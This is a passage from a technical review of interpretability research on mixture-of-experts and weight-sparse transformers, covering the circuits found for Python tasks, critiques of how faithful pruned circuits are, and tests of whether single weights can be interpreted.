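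A dense model scored 0.356 on coverage and 0.608 on reconstruction. An ordinary expert model scored 0.424 and 0.734, and MoE-X scored 0.428 and 0.840. The three models had almost equal prediction losses, at 0.213, 0.212 and 0.211 respectively. Nearly all of MoE-X's gain in reconstruction over the ordinary expert model came from ReLU, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166, and its special router added little. A SoLU model scored lower than the dense model on both measures.

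These models matched in active parameters, but the expert models had four times as many MLP neurons in total. That alone would tend to raise coverage, because it gives more candidates for the best detector of each property. MoE-X also started from the weights of a trained dense model, which makes its loss harder to compare.

On ordinary text, the small version of MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for a small dense model. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. But MoE-X used 180 million parameters per token, while the dense model used 124 million, and MoE-X has roughly 520 million parameters in total because it has eight experts. A dense model with 354 million parameters reached 17.2. The interpretability results are more convincing here, because Yang and colleagues tested descriptions of 1,000 neurons with examples from every tenth of the activation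 range. The small MoE-X matched a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model, and a larger MoE-X did better.

Park and colleagues went further in the number of experts. Their design, MONET, has 262,144 in each layer, which would normally take far too many weights. In one version, the layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half can join any second half:

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b^1_i) + b^2_j.$$

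Since $512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$, the number of weights grows only with the square root of the number of experts. Another version splits the experts in the other direction and performs better. With 4.1 billion parameters, it averaged 51.1% on the eight tests without worked examples, while a dense model with 3.8 billion averaged 52.0%. With five worked examples per question, it scored 55.0% and the dense model 56.7%. The two smaller sizes also scored slightly below their dense counterparts. Unlike most comparisons of expert models, this one matches total parameters, so the small drop in scores favors separation.

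It is less certain that MONET separates its functions. Park and colleagues report that they could remove knowledge of particular domains without harming general performance. On the chess test, however, both versions scored below the dense baseline for interpretability. Yang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the routing method, which makes the experts' scores depend on one another and so keeps the experts from working independently. But their test examined hidden activations, while Park and colleagues' claims concern experts. One of the experts that Park and colleagues present, labelled "Chemical Compounds", responds to "SO2" and "HClO" but also to "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which appear to be food products. It may only detect capital letters in text that looks like a formula. Each expert in the first version also shares each of its halves with 511 others, so changing one half to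 alter a single expert would alter the other 511 too.

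## Weight-sparse transformers and their circuits

Limiting how many neurons are active does not limit how many connections each neuron has. In the main model of Korznikov and colleagues, every neuron reads from and writes to all 256 numbers in the residual stream, so a complete explanation of one neuron has to account for 512 weights. Weight sparsity removes most of those connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They then looked for circuits, including attention, that were small enough to draw connection by connection.

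### Training with most weights at zero

The models are close in design to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and most have eight layers. They learned to predict Python code that versions of GPT-4 had written. About 10 billion tokens of this code were deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion were closer to ordinary Python. As with the children's stories that Korznikov and colleagues used, the hope was that simple text would produce interesting circuits in small models.

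In each training step, a standard optimiser first updates all the weights, including those at zero. The procedure then keeps the largest entries in each table of weights, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. With a target of one in 1,000, it keeps 1,000 entries from a table of a million. A weight at zero can return if an update makes it large enough to be among those kept, so training can improve the choice of connections as well as their values.

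The network starts out dense. The number of nonzero weights falls steadily to its target over the first half of training, then stays there. For the largest and sparsest models, Gao and colleagues got better results by spreading the reduction over the first 80% of training. The sparsity rule also covers the biases and the table that turns input tokens into vectors.

The limit on activations is milder. Wherever a component reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes its result back, the model keeps only the quarter of the values furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. The stream is the sum of many such results, so more of its entries can be nonzero.

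A neuron in one of these models can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, where a channel is a single coordinate of the stream's vectors. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a post for general readers, describes the aim as a few dozen connections per neuron, compared with thousands in an ordinary network. If a feature were spread over 50 channels, every neuron that used the whole feature would need 50 connections to read it. Because each neuron has so few connections, keeping the feature in one channel is more efficient.

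The limit on nonzero weights also makes it reasonable to ask what a single channel of the residual stream represents, as well as what a single neuron does. In a dense model, individual channels have no special status because one can rotate the residual stream without changing the output. The same rotation in a weight-sparse model would fill the weight matrices with nonzero entries and exceed the limit.

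The model adds scores to its final output from a dense table that is exempt from the sparsity rule and records how likely each token is to follow any given token. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries. The sparsest models have only 0.9 million nonzero weights, so that count evidently excludes the table. The table is easy to interpret because it contains only pair frequencies. But it saves the sparse part from memorising them, so the sparse part doesn't achieve the reported losses alone.

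The losses also depend on the training method. Models with fewer nonzero weights needed higher learning rates, and without them, gradually increasing sparsity during training brought no benefit. An older method of making weights sparse gave slightly higher losses at every level of sparsity. Many neurons still died during training. A better method might therefore lower a sparse model's loss without adding connections.

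### Measuring the size of a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In others, the answer depends on whether a loop began with `for` or `while`, whether a list is nested inside another list, or whether a file's name suggests that the program will read it or write to it.

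A circuit for one of these tasks consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a single channel of an attention head (one number in its queries, keys or values), or a residual channel at a point where a component reads from or writes to it. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges. These nodes are much smaller than the whole attention heads used in many earlier circuits.

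To find the circuit for a task, a pruning procedure learns which nodes the model can do without. Each node $i$ has a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if an adjustable number $\tau_i$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The node's activation $x_i$ becomes

$$m_i\,x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i,$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is its average activation on ordinary training text. A node that is switched on works normally. One that is switched off stays at its average whatever the input, which is mean ablation.

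The procedure adjusts the numbers $\tau_i$ to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for every node left on. A tiny change in $\tau_i$ usually doesn't flip the switch, so it doesn't show whether to raise or lower $\tau_i$. The procedure therefore calculates each adjustment using the slope of a smooth curve instead of the switch's own slope. Afterwards, it searches for the number of nodes that brings the task loss to a target, usually 0.15. At that loss, a typical probability for the correct continuation is about 86%. Guessing between the two continuations would give a loss of 0.69.

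The same switches apply to every example of a task and every position in the text, so each circuit has to handle the task in general. Korznikov and colleagues instead looked for a separate circuit for each prompt.

Mean ablation is also stricter than a common alternative, which swaps activations between two versions of an example. Suppose both versions use the variable name `current` and differ only in whether the variable holds a string or a set. Swapping would not reveal the nodes that carry the name, because their activations are the same in both versions. Mean ablation removes the name along with everything else. Gao and colleagues found the swapping test much easier to pass in early experiments, but thought the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

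Their main score for a model is the geometric mean of its circuits' edge counts across the 20 tasks. This is the twentieth root of the product of the 20 counts, and it keeps a few huge circuits from dominating the score. For example, circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 and an ordinary average of 505.

### Smaller circuits at the same loss

Gao and colleagues' main comparison is between a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss on ordinary Python code. They pruned both models to a range of target losses on the tasks. At any given target, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges. A network therefore doesn't need circuits as large as the dense model's to predict code about this well, although the sparse model needs far more computation to reach that level.

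Some of the sixteenfold difference may follow directly from how the networks are built. Suppose a circuit includes 20 residual channels and 20 neurons that read from them. In a dense model, nearly all of the 400 weights between them are nonzero and count as edges. If a sparse model keeps one in 16 of those weights, its circuit has only 25 edges, even though it has the same number of channels and neurons.

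The extra edges still matter to anyone trying to explain the dense circuit, since any of the 400 weights might be important. But many of them might do almost nothing, and the procedure cannot discard them individually because it removes whole nodes. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be ideal. Doing so in both models would give a better idea of how many of the dense model's connections matter.

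They also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the sparse model intact, and performance on the tasks became severely worse. In the story model, by contrast, "mirror" remained likely after Korznikov and colleagues removed a circuit that could produce it. The Python circuits seem to have fewer substitutes elsewhere in the network.

A circuit can perform its task while everything else is fixed at its average, and the model performs badly without the circuit. These results don't establish that the circuit works the same way inside the intact model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication of the main results, presents evidence that it works differently there.

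### Trading capability against circuit size

Gao and colleagues also trained models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights (L0) and about 7 million to 1.9 billion total parameters, counting the zeros. Larger models were wider but had the same number of layers.

When the total size was fixed, reducing L0 made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. When L0 was fixed, making the model wider reduced both circuit size and loss. Across these models, the loss was roughly between 1.0 and 1.3, and the average circuit had roughly 500 to 4,000 edges. The researchers call the best combinations of loss and circuit size a frontier, along which smaller circuits always come with a higher loss. Wider models move the frontier, allowing smaller circuits at the same loss.

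A model improves when it is made wider, even if it gets no more connections. A wider model has more places to put them, and the choice of places carries information. When 0.9 million of 7.4 million weights are nonzero, or one in eight, the pattern of positions can hold about 4.3 bits per connection. This rises to about 12.4 bits when the same number of nonzero weights is spread among 1.9 billion, or about one in 2,000. The wider model therefore has more capacity than its L0 indicates, even though each of its neurons has, on average, only one-sixteenth as many connections.

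This result fits the view that integration saves resources. Spreading the same number of connections over many more neurons made the models better, when it should have made them worse if capability depended on dense interaction. Width and L0 can partly substitute for each other over the limited range tested, but the models only predict Python, and the results don't show whether width could keep replacing dense connections in a much more capable model.

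Making the models wider improved capability and separation together, but training them longer lowered the loss while generally making the circuits for the same simple tasks larger. Perhaps a model that has learned more about Python uses additional cues even when a simple rule would be enough.

A moderate limit on activations improved the frontier, but a severe one made it worse. Gao and colleagues also found that weight sparsity allowed more nodes to be active at once before features became polysemantic. This may help explain why Bricken and colleagues still found polysemantic neurons when they made activations sparse but let every neuron connect to everything.

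### Closing a string

A circuit with a thousand edges is too large to explain by hand, so Gao and colleagues closely studied three tasks whose circuits looked simple, spending about one researcher-day on each. They removed unnecessary nodes that pruning had left behind, then changed activations to check that each node did what they thought it did.

The clearest circuit closes strings and has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model has to predict `")` after `print("hello` and `')` after `print('hello`. The opening parenthesis and quotation mark form one token, as does the closing pair.

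The two opening tokens write to different residual channels. In the first layer, two MLP neurons read those channels and write to two others. One, the "quote detector", is positive for both single and double quotation marks. The other, the "quote type classifier", is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

The next step takes place ten layers later, in a single attention head. Its key comes from the quote detector and its value from the quote type classifier. The last token has a positive query, so it matches the position where the detector is positive and not the text in between. Suppose there are 50 tokens and the opening mark's score is higher than all the others by 8. Attention uses exponentials of the scores, so the opening mark gets

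$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 49} \approx 98\%$$

of the head's attention. The head copies the value from there to the last position. The result is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, and the output weights turn it into the right closing token. The head needs both signals because it has to find an opening mark of either kind before it can copy which kind it was.

Gao and colleagues are confident that the model closes strings this way on their examples. They describe the query as constant, and tested this by fixing it at one value on all kinds of code. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. A constant therefore reproduces most of the query's effect on the loss, but perhaps not all of it.

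Some of the circuit's nodes keep their meaning outside the task. In ordinary code, the channel that carries the answer to the output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers chose this channel as a good example and report that other nodes are less purely monosemantic.

### Counting brackets

The second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with `]` or `]]`. The model has learned a cruder method than the natural one, which is to add one for every opening bracket and subtract one for every closing bracket.

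An opening bracket writes to three residual channels. In layer 2 (counting from zero), an attention head adds these together into one value channel, which acts as an "open bracket detector". The head's queries are almost zero, so no position matches better than any other, and the head takes a plain average over the text so far. If there have been $b$ opening brackets in $n$ tokens, the head writes a number proportional to

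$$\frac{b}{n}$$

to a single residual channel. A higher number stands for deeper nesting.

A head in layer 4 then turns this into a yes-or-no answer. It uses the depth signal as its query, and it has an attention sink, a learned constant that competes with the real tokens for attention. If $q$ is the query, $k_j$ is the key at position $j$, and $s$ is the sink's score, the share of attention that goes to real tokens is

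$$\frac{\sum_j e^{qk_j}}{e^{s} + \sum_j e^{qk_j}}.$$

Suppose there are 20 tokens, the sink scores 12, and each real token scores 6 in a flat list and 12 in a nested one. Together, the real tokens then get about 5% of the attention in the flat list and 95% in the nested one. Doubling the depth signal therefore switches the head from almost off to almost fully on, and the head promotes `]]` when it is on.

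This mechanism should cause two kinds of mistake. The average falls as the text gets longer, even if the nesting stays the same. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens give the same average, 1/20, as one in 20 tokens, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The head also averages over all the earlier text, so a stray opening bracket before a flat list should make the list look nested.

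Gao and colleagues found both mistakes. A code comment that read "Don't get distracted" and ended with an opening bracket led the model to close a flat list with `]]`. They also tested nested lists with up to about 70 elements. On the longer ones, the full, unpruned model wrongly preferred `]`, and its mistakes closely followed the fall in the depth signal. These tests provide better evidence than the circuit's accuracy on the original task, because the pruning procedure had not optimised for them. A description that fitted only the original examples would have been unlikely to predict errors in the full model.

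Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they might average brackets too. But many different mechanisms might fail on long nested lists if, for example, such lists are rare in the training data. A depth signal in a dense model that falls as the list gets longer would be more convincing evidence.

A broader comparison of the two kinds of model has a similar difficulty. Gao and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens and found a correlation of 0.93 between a sparse and a dense model, almost as high as the 0.94 between two dense models that started from different random weights. The same tokens are evidently hard for both kinds of model to predict. However, any competent model should predict a closing parenthesis more easily than the name of a new variable, so a high correlation is weak evidence that the models work in the same way.

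The published drawing of the bracket circuit has only seven nodes and four edges, after some simplification by hand. Gao and colleagues left out attention in layer 3, which strengthens the depth signal, and the last MLP layer, which adjusts the output. They rescaled the remaining nodes to compensate.

Gao and colleagues warn that rescaling can hide superposition, so they checked whether the parts they had left out were redundant. When they replaced layer 3's contribution to the depth channel with a scaled copy of layer 2's, the loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007 per token. Removing the contribution raised it by 0.004. Most of what layer 3 adds to that channel therefore seems to duplicate layer 2. They say they are "reasonably confident" about this circuit, a weaker claim than they make for the one that closes strings.

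### Tracking a variable

The third task is to remember what type of value a variable holds. A program begins with `current = set()` or `current = ""`, and several lines later `current` appears again. If `current` is a set, the next token should be `.add`, and if it is a string, `+=`.

The model seems to solve this with two attention heads. In layer 4, one head copies the variable's name to the position of `set()` or `""`, which then holds both the name and the type. In layer 6, when `current` appears again, another head uses the name to find that position and copies the type to the end of the text. Ordinary language models continue repeated patterns in much the same way, with one head attaching information to a position and another using it to find that position later.

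Gao and colleagues give only a rough account of this circuit. From inspecting it, they believe it works this way, but they did not reduce it to a handful of clear nodes like those in the quotation circuit. For both the bracket and the variable circuits, they used OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, which has about 0.4 billion parameters and is free to download, so others can check these accounts.

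### Connections that lead elsewhere

Gao and colleagues found all three circuits by starting from a task. Ideally, one could find circuits without a task, by working out what each node represents and following the edges between nodes. To judge how feasible this would be, they counted all the connections between the main parts of each circuit and the rest of the network.

| Circuit | Parts counted | Their connections |
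|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 |
| Counting brackets, parts left out of the drawing | 11 attention channels, 48 neurons | a further 1,217 |
| Tracking a variable | 7 attention channels | 100 |

Someone tracing the quotation circuit without examples of the task would have to examine 41 connections, 32 of which lead outside the circuit. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that this is manageable. For the bracket circuit, the total is 1,500 connections, and they think tracing it this way would probably be difficult. They say the variable circuit might be difficult too.

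The counts don't show how strongly the circuits interact with the rest of the model. Simon's near-decomposability concerns the strength of interactions, and 32 weak connections could matter less than a single strong one. On the quotation task, holding the other inputs at their averages does little harm, so the circuit is nearly separate there. In other code, the same connections may be essential to what these neurons do. Parts can look more separate on a narrow set of examples than they do overall, as with Elhage and colleagues' toy features that never occurred together.

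A node with connections that lead elsewhere isn't necessarily polysemantic either. Many parts of a Python model could use a signal that marks the inside of a string, so the node that carries it might have many outgoing connections and still do only one job. To find out, one has to examine the other connections on ordinary code. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studies single weights instead of the circuit for a chosen behaviour, and its conclusion is encouraging. If most weights do have a clear role across ordinary code, it may be possible to understand parts of the network without choosing a task first.

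### Smeared concepts and harder tasks

Even in these models, the separation is incomplete. Gao and colleagues report that concepts are often still "smeared across a number of nodes", which also take part in other tasks, though much less than in dense models. This is more common in the circuits for harder tasks.

They suggest two possible reasons. Sharing a few nodes among several concepts might be fundamentally useful to a model, in which case some integration would remain at any size. Or the models might still be too narrow, in which case making them much wider would remove the smearing. These models have thousands of channels, whereas sparse autoencoders can have millions of units. The second explanation is plausible because circuits shrank as models grew wider in the frontier results, but nobody has tried widths anywhere near a million.

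A small circuit may also be harder to understand than its size suggests, because a node can carry information in how strongly it is active. The bracket circuit uses one channel to distinguish between positions outside a list, inside a flat list, and inside a nested list. To see how common this is, Gao and colleagues replaced every node in a circuit with a two-valued switch. Many circuits still worked. The results were noisy, but wider models generally did better at a fixed L0.

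When they changed L0 instead, models with more nonzero weights usually did better, even though their circuits are larger. The two measures of interpretability therefore give conflicting results on whether fewer connections help. This may be because a model with very few connections has to send more information through each one. Some of the reduction in circuit size might then come from packing several values into one channel, much as an ordinary network packs several features into one neuron.

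Gao and colleagues also say that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters remains a challenge. The three circuits cover only three narrow choices in Python, so most of the computation in even these models is unexplained, and OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the models remain uninterpreted.

Leo Gao, who posts as leogao (2025) on the AI Alignment Forum, hopes to eventually train a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied by asking how the method would scale to larger circuits, since a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve much more than two neurons and two attention channels.

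Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviours in more capable models to be extremely large even if the method works well, and think researchers may need automated tools to understand them. They also consider the more pessimistic possibility that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Their experiments can't rule this out, because a model can do all 20 tasks without anything like planning or extended reasoning.

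But a task could be hard to describe simply without requiring an integrated system. A circuit with a million edges might be too large for anyone to describe simply, yet consist of thousands of parts that each do one clear job. An integrated system in the strong sense would have no such parts at any level of detail. If circuits for harder tasks turn out to be very large, researchers will have to check whether they divide into smaller circuits to tell which kind they have found.

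## Whether the extracted circuits are the model's own

The pruning procedure of Gao and colleagues finds a small set of nodes that can do a task while every other node is held at its average. The model doesn't normally run in that state, so it may do the task in some other way. Jacob Drori's *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, written in the Anthropic Fellows Program and published on LessWrong in February 2026, reports several differences between how the pruned circuits and the full models work. These differences make small circuits weaker evidence about integration than they first appear.

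### Repeating the experiment on stories

Drori trained two-layer transformers on SimpleStories, a collection of simple English stories. In his three sparse models, between one weight in 64 and one in 500 was nonzero. He compared them with a much narrower dense model. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after an opening such as "when mia was at the park". In a harder task, the pronoun had to match the first of two names, so "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" should continue with "her". The last task was to decide whether a sentence ended with a question mark or a full stop.

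On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the question-mark task, only two of the three did, and by a smaller margin. Drori counted nodes rather than edges, so his result isn't open to the objection that a sparse model has fewer edges between the same nodes almost by construction. But his models had from 0.5 million to 1.4 million nonzero weights, so his comparison is rougher than the original.

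The circuits also seemed to make sense. In the two-name task, for example, an attention head reads mainly from the start of the sentence, and its values indicate whether the name there is male or female. Drori then checked whether the intact models worked the same way.

### Circuits that behave unlike the model

He began with a nonsense version of the pronoun task, which a language model would not normally perform. The correct continuation was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning found about 30 nodes that brought the loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability above 95% for the nonsense continuation. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

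A network with 10,000 nodes has more than $10^{87}$ subsets of 30 nodes, so a search over them can find a circuit that works by accident. Drori also cites earlier work in which similar methods found circuits that did well on image tasks in networks with random weights. Part of the nonsense circuit may still reflect the model's own computation, because the circuit has to distinguish men's names from women's and the model does that anyway. But the part that turns this distinction into "when" or "is" corresponds to nothing the intact model does with such sentences. Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit. A circuit of 10 nodes is therefore better evidence of the model's own computation than one of 30, though neither proves much.

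Other circuits did a real task but left out an important step. In the intact model, one head finds the name by attending strongly to it from the last token. The pruned circuit for the ordinary pronoun task omits this step. It includes the same head but none of its query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else. If the name is one of eight tokens, the head passes on an eighth of the name's value and almost nothing from the other seven.

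Some nodes also changed their role. In a circuit for the two-name task, one node was negative on female names after pruning but positive on male names in the intact model. This change is fairly mild, since the node can distinguish the two groups either way. Another node in that task changed in a more troubling way. In the pruned model, its activation at the last token depended on the gender of the first name and raised or lowered the score for "him" accordingly, but in the intact model, its activation there didn't depend on the first name at all. Similarly, a node that detected questions in the pruned model did not do so in the intact one.

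*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi, 2026) reports a comparable change in GPT-2 after the kind of pruning used to make models smaller. A known circuit of 26 attention heads picks out the right name in sentences about two people. Removing the 30% of MLP neurons with the smallest weights left all 26 heads in place, but the heads that normally promote the right name now suppressed it, and the model chose correctly only 17.7% of the time. A head's contribution evidently depends on the output of the surrounding neurons.

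In his last test, Drori examined how circuits generalise. He pruned for the two-name task using only sentences in which the names had opposite genders. A model can answer these correctly by either matching the gender of the first name or choosing the opposite gender to the second. If both people are women, the first rule still gives "her", but the second wrongly gives "him". The intact model was right 89% of the time on opposite-gender sentences and 81% on same-gender ones, so it can't have relied mainly on the second name.

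Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun on same-gender sentences. They apparently implemented the rule about the second name.

The intact model may use that rule a little, which would help explain why it does worse when the names have the same gender. Pruning would then have isolated a real but minor route through the network, which would be wrongly taken for the whole mechanism. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls the general problem circuit non-uniqueness, which occurs when two different circuits in one model both keep its accuracy within a chosen tolerance. The paper measures their overlap by dividing the number of edges they share by the number of distinct edges across both. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 20 in common, would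 overlap by 20/180, or 11%. When such pairs exist, good performance alone can't show which circuit the model uses.

The 77 runs are also not fully independent, because Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task, then used them in every run. He acknowledges that his settings may have been lucky for some models and unlucky for others, so the proportion of bad circuits could change with better tuning.

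### The normalisation loophole

The final LayerNorm can let a pruned model match the original's output without most of the nodes the original uses. It divides the residual stream by its overall size before the model scores the possible next tokens. Suppose 20 nodes each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and the whole stream has a size of 40. After the division, the signal is 20/40, or 0.5. A circuit that keeps only two of those nodes has a signal of 2 before the division, but if pruning has also shrunk the stream to a size of 4, the result is again 0.5. The two nodes then produce the same signal as all 20, much as LayerNorm restored weak activations in the SoLU models.

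Drori confirmed that the stream was smaller in pruned models. He then closed the loophole by running the intact model on the same text, recording its LayerNorms' divisors, and using them in the pruned model. In the example, the two nodes would then give a signal of only 2/40. With this change, the circuits needed to reach a given loss were much larger.

Freezing the LayerNorms did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. In the model with a width of 3,072, the circuits did better on same-gender sentences. In the model with a width of 1,024, they did worse, which surprised Drori. He still thinks freezing is the right choice, but it evidently doesn't solve the whole problem.

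The original experiments have similar loopholes. Gao and colleagues used a variant of LayerNorm that also divides by the size of the residual stream. They rescaled and shifted the pruned model's final scores to fit the task, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

### What should replace a removed node

Gao and colleagues held unwanted nodes at their averages (mean ablation), while Drori set them to zero in his replication because this gave smaller circuits at the same loss in nearly all his comparisons. A commenter on his post reported generally finding the opposite. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Because the methods differ, his results don't show how often the original Python circuits have the same faults.

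Circuit size depends on such choices more generally. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways in which ablation experiments vary, and even "mean ablation" is ambiguous, according to the discussion below it. If researchers average over examples of the task, the frozen nodes still carry the information those examples share, such as that a name comes next, whereas if they average over general text, the circuit has to compute that itself. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) sets each ablated node to the constant that minimizes loss, and finds smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods. By Drori's argument, that improvement alone is no reason to trust the circuits more.

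Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter test with two requirements. First, if two values of a node have the same meaning under an explanation, swapping one for the other must not harm performance. Second, if a node is irrelevant under the explanation, it must be replaceable with any value it takes on ordinary text, not just its average. In early experiments, they found the second requirement alone much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

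They nevertheless defended mean ablation. Freezing nodes may put the network into an unusual state, but they argued that this should harm performance much more often than help it, and so is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. That is reasonable for nodes chosen in advance, but pruning searches for nodes whose removal leaves the loss low, so it will tend to find the cases where freezing helps.

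Another commenter on Drori's post explained how this can happen. Suppose two nodes outside a circuit both matter, but one adds 3 to the score of the right answer and the other subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so they appear irrelevant in the usual test. The commenter proposed removing only some of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen at random or by an adversary that tries to make the loss as high as possible. An adversary would remove only the node that adds 3, and the circuit would fail the test.

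This test is much more demanding than ordinary ablation, which checks only one combination of nodes to remove. Even with only three nodes outside the circuit, there are eight combinations. The test may also close the normalisation loophole, because the adversary can leave enough activity in place to keep the stream at its usual size. If the adversary could pick different nodes for every text, it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so the commenter's group makes it pick one set for a whole batch.

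In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used adversarial ablation on an ordinary dense language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its weights into small components and trained this division so that the components labelled unnecessary for a given text can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly. The approach is therefore practical at a modest scale, but nobody has yet reported using it to prune the weight-sparse models.

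Drori devised a simpler check. He ranked all the nodes by how much ablating each one raised the task loss, then counted how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. He isn't convinced that this discredits the circuits, because many of the missing nodes were active on nearly every input and may only keep the network's activations in their normal range.

Pruning is not the only method that can produce unfaithful circuits. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a popular tool that traces circuits through a simplified copy of a model. In a toy model whose logic the researchers knew, the tool could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same answers.

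### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove one nonzero weight, leave the rest of the model intact, and see where in ordinary text its predictions change. They don't use task circuits or search for a set of nodes to remove, so they can't select nodes whose effects happen to cancel out.

For each weight, a language model reads the passages where the removal matters most and writes up to 100 candidate descriptions as short computer programs. A description might be "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To test it, the researchers let the weight work only at positions that fit the description. If $L_0$ is the intact model's loss, $L_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is the loss with the weight working only where description $f$ applies, then

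$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

They repeat the calculation with the weight working only where the description does not apply, and call the result the inverse. A weight counts as interpretable if its recovery is at least 75%, its inverse is at most 25%, and its description fits no more than half of all positions. The weight in the "import" and "from" example comes from one of Gao and colleagues' models and has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. A description that picked half the positions at random would score about 50% on both and fail.

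The best of 100 descriptions could be a lucky guess, so the researchers test it on new text. They also apply a stricter standard, under which a weight must pass reliably on average over ten more samples.

| Model | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
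| Dense, general text (Pythia, 70 million parameters) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports the results under the more lenient standard, 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The full paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. Under the stricter standard, the percentages are lower but the contrast between sparse and dense models is larger, because most of the dense models' successes disappeared when the text changed.

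Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models can be explained if the zeros, which do nothing, are counted. This is true but uninformative, since about 99% of the weights in the Python model are zero and the statement would hold even if nobody could explain any of the rest.

The percentages for nonzero weights probably understate how many are interpretable. The programs look only at nearby tokens, and most just check whether the current token is on a list. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when descriptions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also look back eight tokens. A weight whose role depends on the subject of a sentence, for instance, would count as uninterpretable even if that role were clear. The choice of language model also changed the results by up to 30 percentage points, although the four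 models always ranked in the same order.

The method shows when a weight matters, but not what it does. Still, some neurons with a recognisable job have input weights that contribute to it in different ways. In the Python model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, several of which matter for numbers of a particular length, such as one, two or three digits. In the sparse story model, a neuron that responds to verbs of speech has 86 nonzero input weights. Among the 20 most influential, six respond to words like "whispered" and "shouted", while three others lower the neuron's activation on words like "thought" and "believed".

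### Sparse connections and separate functions

Drori limits his verdict to the pruning algorithm and says his results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. Some of the case for these models doesn't depend on pruning. Leo Gao's post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* presents weight sparsity as a straightforward way to be sure that interactions are sparse. The bracket-counting circuit also has independent support, because it predicted mistakes that the unpruned model then made.

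But sparse connections don't guarantee separate functions. If each node sends signals to ten others, one node can influence up to a thousand in three steps, so a network could have few connections and still fail to be nearly decomposable.

The nodes that changed roles are some evidence of integration, because disabling one part of a nearly decomposable system should leave the other parts doing much the same work. But setting hundreds of nodes to zero disturbs the network far more than anything in normal operation does, and the pruning procedure had selected circuits that worked under that disturbance. The changes therefore show that a node's role can depend on the rest of the network, but not that it usually does.

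The results for single weights support the opposite conclusion. In the intact sparse models, about 10–15% of the sampled nonzero weights reliably matter in a describable set of contexts, which would be surprising if no part had a function of its own. The status of the other weights is unknown. The low percentages for dense models are harder to interpret, because a dense model's parts could be combinations of weights that make sense only together.

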